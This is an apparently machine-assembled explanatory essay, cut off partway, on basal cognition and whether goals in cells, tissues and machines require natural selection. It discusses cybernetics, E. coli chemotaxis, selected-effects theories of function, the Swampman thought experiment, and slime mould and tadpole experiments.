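# Basal cognition and whether goal-directed systems need evolution

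## What does the claim say, and what do its words mean?

Basal cognition is the study of sensing, memory, learning and decision-making in simple organisms, most of which have no brain and no nerve cells. The bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims towards sugar, is a standard example. Some researchers in the field, above all the biologist Michael Levin of Tufts University, make the wider claim that goals and preferences occur in many kinds of system, from small networks of molecules to whole animals, and that evolution is only one of the processes that can produce them. Much of the argument over that claim depends on the meanings of "goal", "preference" and "agent", which people use in different ways.

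*E. coli* swims by rotating thin filaments on its surface. It travels in a roughly straight line for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration around it is rising, so its runs towards sugar last longer than its runs away, and it drifts towards the sugar without steering. Lyon and Cheng (2023), in *Basal cognition*, point out that the cell has to compare its chemical surroundings now with those a moment earlier, so it needs at least a short-term memory.

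This cell has a goal in the cybernetic sense, which is a state that a system has some ability to reach or keep despite disturbance. (Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines.) If an experimenter moves the sugar to the other side of the dish, the cell's drift reverses, and if a current carries the cell off, it climbs the sugar gradient again. Where the cell ends up depends much more on where the sugar is than on where the cell began. The definition doesn't require the system to feel desire or be aware of anything.

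### Basal cognition

Lyon, Keijzer and colleagues (2021) set out the approach in *Reframing cognition*. Their premise is that the cognitive sciences should work as the other life sciences do. On this view, researchers should find out how organisms on the lower branches of the evolutionary tree come to know, value and exploit parts of their surroundings while avoiding harm, then use the findings to understand organisms that evolved later, including humans. *Reframing cognition* lists six capacities: sensing or perception, memory, valence, learning, decision-making and communication. Valence means that some things count as good or bad for the organism, which shows in what it approaches and avoids. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, also include anticipation and note that the list is based on capacities researchers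 had already observed in bacteria. Scientists can study each capacity more or less separately, and an organism may have only some of them.

Lyon and Cheng insist that basal cognition is "a method, not a kind of cognition". The word "basal" describes the organisms that researchers choose to study. They use the ordinary biological method of finding the simplest case, extracting principles from it and testing them on more complex cases. The name dates from a 2018 workshop in Austria, but Lyon and Cheng trace the work to 1683, when Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw "animalcules" moving in plaque from his own teeth, and to a wave of experiments on microbial behaviour after Darwin. Psychologists then lost interest, partly because of behaviourism and partly because they could not see enough through their microscopes.

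Lyon and Cheng adopt a definition of cognition as the mechanisms by which an organism becomes familiar with its environment, values it and interacts with it productively to meet its existential needs, the most basic of which are survival, growth and reproduction. By this definition all life is cognitive, which many philosophers and biologists find far too broad. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims report the objections that what people call "learning" in a cell without neurons may resemble animal learning only on the surface, and that cognition requires mental representations of a kind bacteria lack. For the wider claim about goals, it matters more that the definition applies to organisms, which have needs of their own, and gives no guidance about a thermostat or a robot.

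### Goals and feedback

The cybernetic idea of a goal came from people thinking about machines and animals together. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to make purpose a respectable concept in science. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their paper grew out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one.

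Rosenblueth and colleagues counted any change in a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour. They sorted behaviour into successive levels by what an outside observer can detect, regardless of what the thing is made of. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event.

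| Kind of behaviour | What distinguishes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The object does not supply the energy for what it does | A thrown object; a soaring bird |
| Active, without purpose | The object supplies the energy, but its movement heads for no particular end state | A clock |
| Purposeful, without feedback | The movement has a goal, but no signal from the goal corrects it on the way | A frog's strike at a fly |
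| Purposeful, with feedback, not predictive | Signals from the goal correct the movement as it goes on | An amoeba following a source |
| Purposeful, with feedback, predictive | The movement heads for where the target will be | A cat chasing a mouse |

There are different orders of prediction. The cat has to predict one path, whereas a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict two, the target's and the stone's.

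A clock's maker had a purpose, but the clock's movement does not approach any final condition. A gun is similar, since someone can use it for a purpose or fire it at random. Rosenblueth and colleagues called a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", meaning only that pursuing the target is part of how it performs. Their classification does not settle whether the goal belongs to the torpedo or to the navy that launched it.

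Their definition of purposeful behaviour depends heavily on the words "may be interpreted", and they conceded that it was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept because they thought it useful, and they gained precision by reserving the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining error determines what the system does next.

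A household thermostat set to 20 degrees is a simple example. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and a switch turns the heating on when the reading falls a little below 20 and off when it rises a little above. If somebody opens a window, the room cools and the heating runs for longer. Engineers call this closed-loop control, because the result of each action becomes input that corrects the next. A heater on a timer is an open-loop system. It may bring the room to exactly 20 degrees on an ordinary day, but it runs for the same two hours whether the window is open or shut. When nothing disturbs the room, an observer could not tell the two systems apart by its temperature, so the usual way to look for a goal is to disturb the system and watch how it responds.

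Closed loops can also fail. If a machine that follows a moving light overshoots badly, it corrects even more strongly in the other direction, and its swings widen until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

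*E. coli* belongs with the amoeba on the ladder, but it doesn't work quite like a thermostat. A thermostat responds to its distance from a set point, while the bacterium responds only to whether conditions have just improved and never measures how far it is from the richest spot in the dish. An observer can predict where the cell will go by treating the top of the gradient as its goal, but nothing in the cell need correspond to that place.

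### Goal, preference, representation, feeling

Having a goal and representing it are different, and this is one of several distinctions that people tend to miss. To represent a goal, a system needs an internal state that stands for the condition it is to reach. The setting on a thermostat's dial is arguably a very simple example, since turning the dial changes what the system does from then on. A gradient-climbing bacterium works without such a state, and perhaps some robots do too. According to Lyon and Cheng, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that artificial intelligence had stalled because it relied on internal representations.

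In the thin sense, a system prefers one outcome to another if it reliably tends to bring about the first rather than the second when both are available. *E. coli*, for example, generally uses up the glucose first in a broth of glucose and lactose. A thermostat set to 20 degrees also meets this definition, but only trivially, because its setting is all that makes it bring about 20 degrees rather than 15. The concept of preference starts to add something to that of a goal when a system faces several options and favors them in a stable order.

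A system may correct errors, represent its target and rank its options without experiencing wanting or satisfaction, so evidence of these abilities is not yet evidence of feeling. The field's vocabulary makes this easy to forget. Psychologists use "valence" for the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience, but in work on bacteria it may mean just attraction and repulsion. The difference between having these abilities and feeling matters a great deal when asking whether such systems have moral standing.

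### Four kinds of agent

An agent is a system that somebody credits with acting towards goals, and authors differ on what else a system needs to count as one. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes four concepts of agent, which come from different fields.

The minimal concept covers anything that does something, as opposed to having something happen to it. A rat does something when it moves its paw towards a lever, but not when a scientist takes hold of the paw and moves it, because only in the first case is the immediate cause of the movement inside the rat. Dividing cells and beating hearts are agents by this standard, but a species that goes extinct is not, because extinction happens to it.

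In artificial intelligence textbooks, an intelligent agent is something that senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. A thermostat meets this definition, and so does a plant that grows towards the light.

Economists call an agent rational if its choices are consistent enough that it behaves as if it were maximising some quantity. For example, if it chooses A over B and B over C, it also chooses A over C. The concept requires no particular psychology, and researchers have tested rats, pigeons and insects for this consistency.

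When most philosophers of mind discuss agents, they mean intentional agents, whose beliefs, desires and intentions cause what they do. For example, a woman crosses the road because she wants bread and believes that the bakery is open. Okasha treats it as generally agreed that a bacterium swimming towards oxygen is not acting on a belief about where the oxygen is.

Many disputes about "agency" in cells seem to arise because one person uses the word in the textbook sense and another takes it in the intentional sense. But distinguishing the senses doesn't resolve the whole dispute. Okasha observes that cells, parts of cells and the immune system all count as intelligent agents, so the concept of an intelligent agent cannot identify what is special about organisms. He thinks the missing element is autonomy, which none of his four concepts captures.

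### Four theses

The wider claim is really several claims, and each can be true or false without the others.

- The scale thesis: goals occur at many scales, from networks of molecules through cells and tissues to whole animals.
- The origin thesis: processes other than evolution can produce goal-directed systems. These include engineering and also processes that nobody directs.
- The material thesis: what a system consists of does not settle whether it can have goals.
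- The preference thesis: such systems have preferences as well as goals.

Someone could accept that every living cell has goals and still hold the origin thesis, that only natural selection can produce them. Someone else could hold the material thesis, that goals depend on what a system is made of, and grant them to a bacterium that chemists had built from scratch but not to anything made of silicon. If metal creatures that evolved on another planet had goals, they would be a counterexample to the material thesis but not to the origin thesis.

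The scale thesis has the widest support, at least for whole organisms. Sims (2023), in *The Principle of Dynamic Holism*, writes that basal cognition rests on the assumption that complex cognition evolved from simpler capacities, which selection favoured or preserved because they helped organisms survive and reproduce. Levin, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, extends the thesis to the parts of organisms. He writes that cognition goes all the way down to the molecular level, and cites memory and learning in small networks of interacting chemicals. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, propose measuring cognition by how efficiently a living system searches a problem space, which is the set of states it can move through, such as positions in a dish or possible body shapes.

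Levin also holds the origin thesis. He asks why mutation and selection "should have a monopoly on making minds", and why engineers could not combine the same trial and error with rational design. The engineering half of the thesis is easier to defend, because torpedoes and thermostats exist. But critics can also more easily use it against the thesis, since the engineers who build such devices are products of evolution. A goal-directed system that arose without design or selection would be much stronger evidence.

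The material thesis often appears alongside the origin thesis. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a review of goal-directedness in biology and beyond, states both when it describes a search for what all active agents have in common, "regardless of their composition or provenance". Rosenblueth and colleagues had already argued that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in machines and organisms. They saw the two as different inside, and contrasted the proteins and ionic currents of organisms with the metals and electronic currents of machines. But they thought engineers might some day build with proteins too, and remarked that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, whether it is born or made in a laboratory.

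Levin again makes the clearest statement about preferences, though it concerns living material. He lists them with goals, attention and memories among the things he takes to exist in cells and tissues, and says he has staked his laboratory career on this approach. He also writes, half in jest, that nobody should hire a heating engineer who doesn't think thermostats have "nano-goals", but a nano-goal is not a preference, which involves ranking options. Levin treats all such descriptions as proposals for how to interact with a system, not as statements of what it really is.

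Many researchers who study basal cognition commit themselves only to the scale thesis, and only for organisms. *Reframing cognition*, which Levin co-wrote, calls cognition an "evolved function". Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims want the field to become more evolutionary, and they treat even the spread of cognition across living things as an open question that experiments should decide. Fred Keijzer, another co-author of *Reframing cognition*, wants to free the concept from intuitions about which things have minds. In *Demarcating cognition* (2020), he would tie it to "a material domain of research", which his subtitle identifies as the cognitive life sciences. None of this rules out goals in machines, and biologists can study bacteria without taking a position on that question.

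The origin thesis is also ambiguous. Read as a causal claim, it concerns which processes can produce systems that behave in a goal-directed way, and engineering can produce such systems in the cybernetic sense. Many critics accept that and dispute a constitutive claim, about what makes it true that a system has a goal. Biologists who speak of "teleonomy" mean goal-directedness that natural selection produced without foresight, and the selected-effects account in philosophy holds that a trait's function is the effect for which past selection favoured it. If chemists assembled an *E. coli* cell molecule by molecule, it might swim up a sugar gradient exactly as its natural counterpart does. The copy would have a goal from its first run if goals depend on what a system does now, but not if they depend on a history of selection. Measuring how the two cells swim could not show which view is right.

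## Why do many biologists and philosophers trace all goals to natural selection?

Before Darwin, most naturalists thought that living things looked purposeful because somebody had made them for a purpose. William Paley compared them to a watch, whose parts work together so well that it must have had a watchmaker. Darwin explained the appearance of purpose without a maker. Organisms vary, and some of the differences they pass on to their offspring affect which of them survive and breed. Over enough generations, this can produce eyes, wings and bacteria that drift towards sugar. Many biologists concluded that they could go on talking about goals in nature, provided everyone understood that natural selection had produced them.

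### Purpose without foresight

Biologists took about a century to settle on a way of saying this. Older ideas of purpose outlived Darwin, as Dresow and Love (2023) recount in *Teleonomy*. The embryologist Hans Driesch explained how embryos develop by a special organising principle, and the philosopher Henri Bergson thought a vital impulse drove evolution. Cautious biologists reacted by avoiding the language of purpose. Colin Pittendrigh complained that they would say a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them.

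In 1958 Pittendrigh suggested the word "teleonomic" for all end-directed systems. A turtle crawls up the beach to lay eggs, but the eggs she will lay do not cause the crawl. He wanted a word that would let biologists describe the end of a behavior without implying that the end causes it. He blamed Aristotle for the confusion between the two, which Dresow and Love think is unfair because Aristotle distinguished what a thing is for from what produced it. Pittendrigh also stressed that selection preserves what has already worked, regardless of what will be useful later.

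Other biologists soon used the word "teleonomy" differently. George C. Williams, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), wanted it to name a branch of biology that asks what each trait's function is. Ernst Mayr offered the most definite criterion, which Okasha (2022) sets out in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. For Mayr, a teleonomic process is one that an evolved program guides to an endpoint, such as a salmon's arrival in the stream where it hatched. He was thinking mainly of instructions in DNA. He called a program "closed" if its instructions are fixed and "open" if learning can modify it, and he thought that most complex animal behaviour came from open programs. Because the program exists before the salmon sets out, the salmon's future arrival doesn't have to cause its journey. By this criterion, evolution itself has no goal, because it has no program. In an interview late in his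 life, Mayr accepted that lions that split up to surround their prey are acting on a plan, but said that a cosmic drive to perfection "simply doesn't exist".

Mayr knew the cybernetic account of goals and rejected it. He thought that negative feedback makes a goal-directed process more precise but is not what makes it goal-directed. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex also runs on an inherited program, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. He added that people recognise goal-directed processes without ever seeing the program. Okasha finds this second point weak, because how people recognise that a process has a goal is a separate question from what makes it true. The notion of a genetic program is a bigger problem. Okasha calls Mayr's reliance on it questionable, and Dresow and Love doubt that it can distinguish processes that have goals from those that don't.

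### What a heart is for

In the 1970s philosophers found a way to explain function without the program. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. The effects that explain why a thing is there now are earlier ones, so no effect has to produce its own cause. People have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood.

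Wright's formula lets in too much. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a break in a hose carrying chlorine and passes out from the fumes before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, so by Wright's formula that is its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by requiring a history of copying and selection. Their versions differ in detail, but for the parts of organisms the selected-effects account comes to roughly this. A trait has the function F if and only if:

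1. the same trait did F in the organism's ancestors;
2. doing F helped those ancestors to survive and reproduce better than rivals that lacked the trait or had a worse version of it;
3. the organism has the trait now partly for that reason.

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise that is useful to doctors. Ancestral hearts did both, so both effects meet condition 1, but only pumping meets conditions 2 and 3. A silent heart that pumped equally well would have spread just as far, but an animal whose heart thumped without pumping would have died. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the difference with a child's toy in which balls of several sizes drop through a series of sieves. If the smallest balls happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small.

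The main attraction of this account is that it allows for malfunction. A heart in cardiac arrest isn't pumping and may never pump again. If its function were whatever it can do now, it would have no function to fail at. On the selected-effects account, it is still for pumping because of what hearts did in earlier generations, so a doctor can say that something has gone wrong with it. A trait can even have a function it rarely performs. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, as Millikan observed, but fertilising eggs is still what they are for. The cybernetic definition of a goal handles malfunction less well. A thermostat with a broken switch can't keep a room at 20 degrees, so by that definition it no longer has that goal.

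A trait can have a function without having a goal, though. Okasha points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is, because antlers are not an activity. To explain goals, a selectionist has to add that the trait steers the organism, or some process in it, towards a result, and that selection favoured the trait because it brought about that result. Even then, it may be unclear which result is the goal. Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day, which keeps the light around them fairly constant. An experimenter with lamps can show that they follow the light. According to Okasha, though, selection probably favoured this habit for a benefit that goes along with the light level, such as safety from predators. The plankton's goal could therefore be described as a certain brightness, based on how they respond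 to lamps, or as safety, based on why the habit evolved.

### Learning and artefacts

A hungry rat that presses a lever by accident and gets food will press it again, even though pressing levers never helped its ancestors leave more offspring. It will also gradually give up movements that bring nothing. Defenders of the selected-effects account explain in two ways how such learned behaviour can have a function. Fred Dretske argued in 1988 that learning can itself give a brain state a function, when the animal comes to use that state to control its movements because of what it indicated in the past. Millikan argued that natural selection favoured the learning mechanism because it produced useful new habits, and that each new habit gets its function from that mechanism.

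*Consciousness* (2025) treats goals, values and functions as closely tied to selection. It lists other kinds besides natural selection, such as deliberate breeding, selection among cultural practices and selection among the parts of a developing body.

Artefacts can get their functions in similar ways. A corkscrew is for pulling corks because its maker intended it to be, and also because people kept copying the corkscrews that worked well. Millikan would trace the maker's intention back to natural selection too, since selection shaped the brain that formed it. On this view, the target-seeking torpedo of the 1940s would have a derived goal, which came from the engineers and the navy. It is harder to say whether training a machine is a form of selection that could give it goals of its own, and the answer depends on how the training works.

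### Two claims and a swamp

The selection view can be a causal claim, that only natural selection or the creatures it has produced can create goal-directed systems, or a constitutive one, that a history of selection is part of what it is to have a goal. A single goal-directed system that arose some other way would refute the causal claim but not the constitutive one, because anyone who held the latter would say that the system only behaved as if it had a goal. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared properties of this kind to sunburn, which is a burn caused by the sun. A lamp may leave skin in exactly the same condition, but the result isn't sunburn, and examining the skin alone would not reveal the difference.

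Mayr's program criterion leaves it unclear which claim he held. He required the program to have evolved, which suggests that history matters. But in a passage that *Foundational issues of network models in biology* quotes, he says that a computer may act purposefully if it has suitable instructions, and in that case the program seems to be enough.

Davidson also supplied the best-known test of the constitutive claim. In a 1987 paper, he imagined lightning striking a dead tree beside him in a swamp. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. This duplicate, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and appears to greet his friends. Davidson was interested in thought and meaning, and he argued that Swampman couldn't recognise anybody because it had never met anybody. Other philosophers saw that the example raises the same difficulty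 for functions and goals.

Swampman is a weak objection to the causal claim, which is about how goal-directed systems arise in the real world, where coincidences this large don't happen. He is a stronger objection to the constitutive claim. Swampman's heart pumps blood, but it has no ancestors, so on the selected-effects account pumping is not its function and a leaking valve is not a malfunction. When Swampman gets hungry and walks to the fridge, the account implies that his leg movements aren't for getting food. Most people find this hard to believe, and a cardiologist would treat his leaking valve like any other patient's.

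Millikan accepted the conclusion. She said she was trying to discover what functions are, much as chemists discovered that water is H2O, rather than describe what people ordinarily mean by "function". A theory of that sort can overrule people's intuitions about imaginary cases. Neander, by contrast, claimed to describe the concept of function that modern biologists use, and she pointed out that biologists already classify animals by descent. A cow-shaped thing that condensed out of a swamp would arguably not be a cow. Her approach also helps with an older objection, that William Harvey worked out what the heart does in the seventeenth century without knowing about evolution, because Harvey may have had a different concept of function.

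Selected-effects theorists would disagree about how long Swampman remains without functions. If learning gives brain states functions directly, as Dretske thought, Swampman could acquire some within days by learning his way around a new town. But if selection must have favoured the learning mechanism itself, he never acquires any, because his mechanism has no evolutionary history.

A less fanciful case would be a mutation that gives a bacterium an enzyme for breaking down a new sugar. The enzyme feeds the cell from the first day, but on the selected-effects account it has no function until selection has favoured it. A defender of the account can reply that this is exactly how biologists distinguish a lucky accident from an adaptation, and the reply seems fair.

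The Swampman case limits the constitutive claim but doesn't refute it. If Swampman finds the kitchen door locked, he goes round by the hall. He has goals in this cybernetic sense as soon as he exists, so they can't require a history of selection. But he may lack any standard by which his heart or his habits could count as going wrong. The constitutive claim is most plausible as an explanation of such standards, because current behaviour alone does not seem to supply them.

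Some researchers base goals on what a system does now instead of on its evolutionary history. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) ask whether a thing could keep itself going, and where applicable reproduce, if moved to a random place in its normal environment. A free-living cell usually could, but a single human gene could not, because it depends on its exact position among the cell's machinery. Bourrat and Barron claim only that whatever passes is a candidate for having goals. Swampman would pass as soon as he came into existence, despite having no evolutionary history. Their test is close to the organisational account, which holds that purposes come from parts that maintain one another and offers a standard of success that doesn't depend on evolutionary history.

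### Goals as adaptations

In *Biological agency* (2025), James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne defend the selection view against recent work on the "agency" of organisms. They criticise the idea that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither its mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They think these two kinds of explanation together cover everything.

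DiFrisco and Gawne use wound healing as an example. A biologist can describe how signalling molecules control clotting, inflammation, the growth of new cells and the rebuilding of tissue, with feedback at each stage. The feedback is set so that the wound usually closes because animals whose wounds closed left more descendants. They argue that adding that the body has the goal of healing would explain nothing further and wouldn't help anyone predict when healing fails. They treat *E. coli*'s preference for glucose in the same way. The bacterium has a set of genes for digesting lactose, which it switches on when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. The switch probably evolved because food supplies vary. They think genes and selection fully explain this behaviour, whether or not one calls it a choice or a preference.

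In their view, an organism's goals are the outcomes that raise its inclusive fitness, its success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and through relatives. They warn against judging an animal's goals by what looks good for it. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically that they develop anaemia, liver damage and bleeding in the gut, and they die soon after the breeding season. Males that researchers kept from mating lived longer. To find out whether the frenzy is adaptive, a biologist has to count offspring and see whether the males that join in leave more.

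Animals also pursue things that do their fitness no good. Some insects that lay their eggs in water will also lay them on panes of glass or car bonnets. Ecologists call this an ecological trap, in which a cue that used to lead animals to a good habitat now leads them to a bad one. It looks like a problem for the view that goals are whatever raises fitness. DiFrisco and Gawne answer that the insect's behaviour is directed at something only because selection once favoured insects that followed the cue. The mechanism has stayed the same even though the surroundings have changed. This answer seems right as far as it goes, and it explains why laying eggs on a car is a mistake. An observer who defined the insect's goal purely by what it homes in on would have to count it as a success.

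DiFrisco and Gawne distinguish two kinds of goal-directedness. The biological kind is adaptation, which yeasts, ferns and mammals all have. The cognitive kind involves representing a goal in the mind, and they think only some animals with complex nervous systems, perhaps very few, can do this. In their view, these two kinds leave nothing for a general notion of agency to explain. They also reject the suggestion that, because human minds evolved gradually, bacteria must have a little of the cognitive kind. Flight also evolved gradually, but that doesn't mean the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little.

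DiFrisco and Gawne write that goal-directedness is due to past selection and "is thus equivalent to adaptation", but the equivalence doesn't follow from the causal claim. The science writer Philip Ball makes this point in *A response to 'Biological agency'* with the example of hunger, which is also due to past selection but isn't the same thing as adaptation. Knowing that hunger is adaptive doesn't explain how it arises in the brain or what an animal does about it. Ball agrees that evolution gave organisms their goals, and he thinks this makes the goals real features of organisms, which biologists can study as they study vision.

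The equivalence is too broad, since antlers and tortoise shells are adaptations but aren't goal-directed. DiFrisco and Gawne could fix this by restricting their claim to adaptations that work by feedback, which is how they describe wound healing. But then the feedback is part of what makes the system goal-directed, and it is reasonable to ask whether the system would still be goal-directed if the same feedback had a different origin. Their best reason for still invoking selection is that behaviour alone often fits many possible goals, so an observer needs something else to tell which goal a system has.

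### Does selection have a monopoly?

In his essay against the slogan that living things are not machines, Levin complains that people who use it credit evolution with producing minds without saying what its "secret sauce" is. Unless someone can identify that ingredient, he sees no reason to think that only mutation and selection can produce minds, since cells are made of the same kind of matter that engineers use. He imagines a friendly, eloquent alien that is shiny and metallic, and that other minds may have helped create. He asks whether people who hold the slogan would judge the alien's moral standing by what it can do, what it is made of or how it came about.

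This is a good argument against the strongest form of the causal claim. Natural selection is an ordinary physical process, and nobody has given a reason why it alone could produce a system that corrects its own errors. Selection is one way to find the few arrangements of matter that work among the enormous number that don't, and engineers have other ways.

It is less effective against the version of the causal claim that most people would defend, which allows selection to act indirectly, through its products. Engineers are such products, and if they use "those same techniques", as Levin proposes, what they build will have its own history of variation and selection. Millikan could readily say that such a machine had functions.

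Asking why only mutation and selection should be able to make minds doesn't refute the constitutive claim. Things other than the sun can redden skin, but only redness caused by the sun is sunburn. The metallic visitor doesn't do much to refute the claim either, because it presumably learned to talk and may have had makers, and a selectionist could derive its goals from that history. Levin would probably reject the question of what a system really is, since he doesn't think it has a single answer. That may be a good reason for an experimenter to ignore the constitutive claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

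The two sides disagree less about ordinary biology than their rhetoric suggests. *Mind Everywhere* (2026), which defends a broad framework for goal-directedness in biology and other domains, grants that natural selection "and nothing more" could explain many adaptations. It objects that selection doesn't help researchers discover what unfamiliar systems can do.

### The goals people invent

A bigger problem for the selection view is an exception that DiFrisco and Gawne make themselves. They accept that humans can set goals with no direct relation to fitness, such as those of sports and other games. They add that this takes a degree of psychological and social complexity that most species plainly lack, so it is no reason to credit all organisms with agency.

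The exception is compatible with the causal claim, since selection produced the human brain and the brain produced chess. But it undermines the constitutive claim, at least if that claim is meant to cover all goals. A player who is trying to checkmate her opponent has that goal even though none of her ancestors gained anything by checkmating anyone. On DiFrisco and Gawne's own account, she has the goal because she represents it, whether or not selection directly produced that ability. So in at least one kind of case, a system's present state is enough for it to have a goal, and its history explains only how it became capable of that state.

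This gives a strange result for Swampman. His brain is in the same state as Davidson's, so if representing a goal depends only on the present state of the brain, he can really want to win at chess. But his heart isn't for pumping and his immune system isn't aimed at fighting infection, because those would be biological goals and he has no ancestors. Millikan avoids this result by holding that representation depends on history too. She doesn't need the human exception, because on her view selection favoured the mechanisms that form desires when people often went on to get what they desired, and a new desire takes its function from those mechanisms, however odd its object. Her view is more consistent, but it means that Swampman wants nothing.

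DiFrisco and Gawne's version gives a more plausible account of Swampman's wishes, but it requires them to give up the claim that all goals depend on selection. They can still say that every goal without a mind behind it is an adaptation. Biologists can test at least the causal part of that narrower claim by putting cells and tissues into situations their ancestors never met and seeing whether they still reach a definite result.

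## Do cells and tissues pursue goals without a brain?

Frog tadpoles can repair faces that a laboratory drug has deformed, and a flatworm can regrow its whole head, including the brain. Both look goal-directed in the cybernetic sense, since the tissues restore a particular state after a disturbance. The usual objection is that chemical feedback explains the repair and the word "goal" adds nothing. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin (2019) proposes judging goal descriptions by whether they help researchers predict and control a system better than rival descriptions do. He thinks nobody can say in advance whether such a description is literal or a metaphor. For the tadpole and the flatworm, a goal description would have to do better than the best available account of the mechanism.

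### How a bacterium finds sugar

*E. coli* is a good first test because biologists know nearly all the parts of the machinery behind its runs and tumbles.

1. Run. Motors at the base of the cell's filaments turn anticlockwise, and the filaments wrap into a bundle that drives the cell forward.
2. Tumble. One or more motors reverse, the bundle comes apart, and the cell turns on the spot for about a tenth of a second.
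3. Sense. Receptors in the cell's membrane switch on an enzyme called CheA, which attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY. The altered CheY drifts to the motors and makes them reverse. When sugar binds to the receptors, CheA slows down, the motors reverse less often, and the current run lasts longer.
4. Adapt. An enzyme called CheR steadily adds methyl groups, which are small chemical tags, to the receptors. Another enzyme, CheB, removes them, mainly from receptors that are active. Methyl groups make a receptor more active, so they gradually cancel the effect of the sugar.

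Sugar binds to the receptors within a fraction of a second, but methylation takes seconds or longer to adjust. Because of this delay, the cell can compare the current sugar concentration, reflected in the bound sugar, with the concentration a few seconds ago, reflected in the methyl groups. If more sugar is bound than the methyl groups have compensated for, conditions have improved and the cell keeps running.

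In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that bacteria make this comparison over time. They suddenly mixed *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, into a stronger solution of a substance that attracts it. The concentration was the same everywhere, so the bacteria had no gradient to follow. The bacteria still swam smoothly for a while, as they would if they were moving toward a higher concentration, and then went back to tumbling at their usual rate.

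A simple equation explains why they went back. If *m* is the number of methyl groups and *a* is the activity of the receptors, then

d*m*/d*t* = *r* − *b* × *a*

where *r* is the steady rate at which CheR adds groups and *b* × *a* is the rate at which CheB removes them. The number stops changing only when *a* = *r*/*b*, and the sugar concentration doesn't appear in that expression. Whatever the concentration outside, the receptors return to the same activity and the cell to the same rate of tumbling. Engineers call this integral control, because *m* adds up the past errors in *a*. The real system comes close to this ideal for some attractants, such as the amino acid aspartate.

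The methylation loop therefore meets the cybernetic definition most strictly, because it has a set point, *r*/*b*, and corrects departures from it. But the state it maintains is a level of activity inside the cell, and a bacterium in rich, well-mixed broth tumbles about as often as one in poor broth. The swimming meets the definition more loosely. Although a tumble on its own has no direction, the swimming forms a closed loop through the outside world, since each run changes the concentration around the cell and the concentration affects how long the run lasts.

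Levin calls chemotaxis, the movement of cells along chemical gradients, an early example of anticipation. This is fair if he means only that the cell keeps moving in a direction where conditions have been improving. But the chemistry predicts the pointless smooth swimming in Macnab and Koshland's experiment, and treating the sugar as the cell's goal does not. For anyone who knows the mechanism, describing chemotaxis in terms of goals is a convenient summary that gives no extra control over the cell.

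### A slime mould's choice

The slime mould *Physarum* is a single cell that can spread over several centimetres as a network of living tubes. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, gives it as an example of decision-making without neurons. He describes an experiment by Nirosha Murugan and colleagues, including himself, in which a slime mould grew towards the heavier of two distant objects.

The experimenters put a piece of slime mould in the middle of a dish of soft gel. They placed one small glass disc on one side and three discs next to one another on the other. The glass gave off no chemicals and the slime mould wasn't touching it. For roughly the first half-day the slime mould grew outwards evenly. It then sent out a long branch, which headed for the three discs about 70 per cent of the time. The preference disappeared when the experimenters gently rocked the dish, changed the stiffness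 of the gel or added a drug that blocks channels sensitive to stretching. The slime mould seems to have been detecting how the weight of the glass deformed the gel.

This is a preference in the thin sense, though "reliably", Levin's word, is too strong for seven times in ten. The slime mould's goal is less clear, since glass is no use to it. When the experimenters stacked the three discs in one pile, the preference vanished even though the weight was the same, so "it seeks the heavier object" is the wrong description. Their computer model explains the results better. In it, the slime mould grows towards the side where more of its edge rests on gel that is strained beyond some threshold, and a pile of discs strains the gel along a narrower stretch than a row does. Thinking of the slime mould as a decision-maker probably gave the researchers the idea of offering it a choice, but the mechanical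 rule predicts its choices better.

A slime mould's memory can be simple. According to Levin, slime moulds that learn to cross a salty bridge to reach food do so by storing the salt itself in their bodies, and the stored salt affects what they do next. He calls this memory direct rather than representational.

### Tadpoles that repair their faces

Tissues are a harder test, because many cells have to produce one shape. Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012), in *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, reported that tadpoles of the clawed frog *Xenopus laevis* with badly deformed faces could grow more normal ones. They had caused the deformities by interfering with a protein that pumps hydrogen ions across cell membranes. Levin later summarised the finding by writing that eyes, jaws and other structures travel along unnatural paths and stop only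 when they reach a correct frog face. The repair that researchers measured happens before metamorphosis begins, although his summary makes it sound as if it happens when the tadpole becomes a frog.

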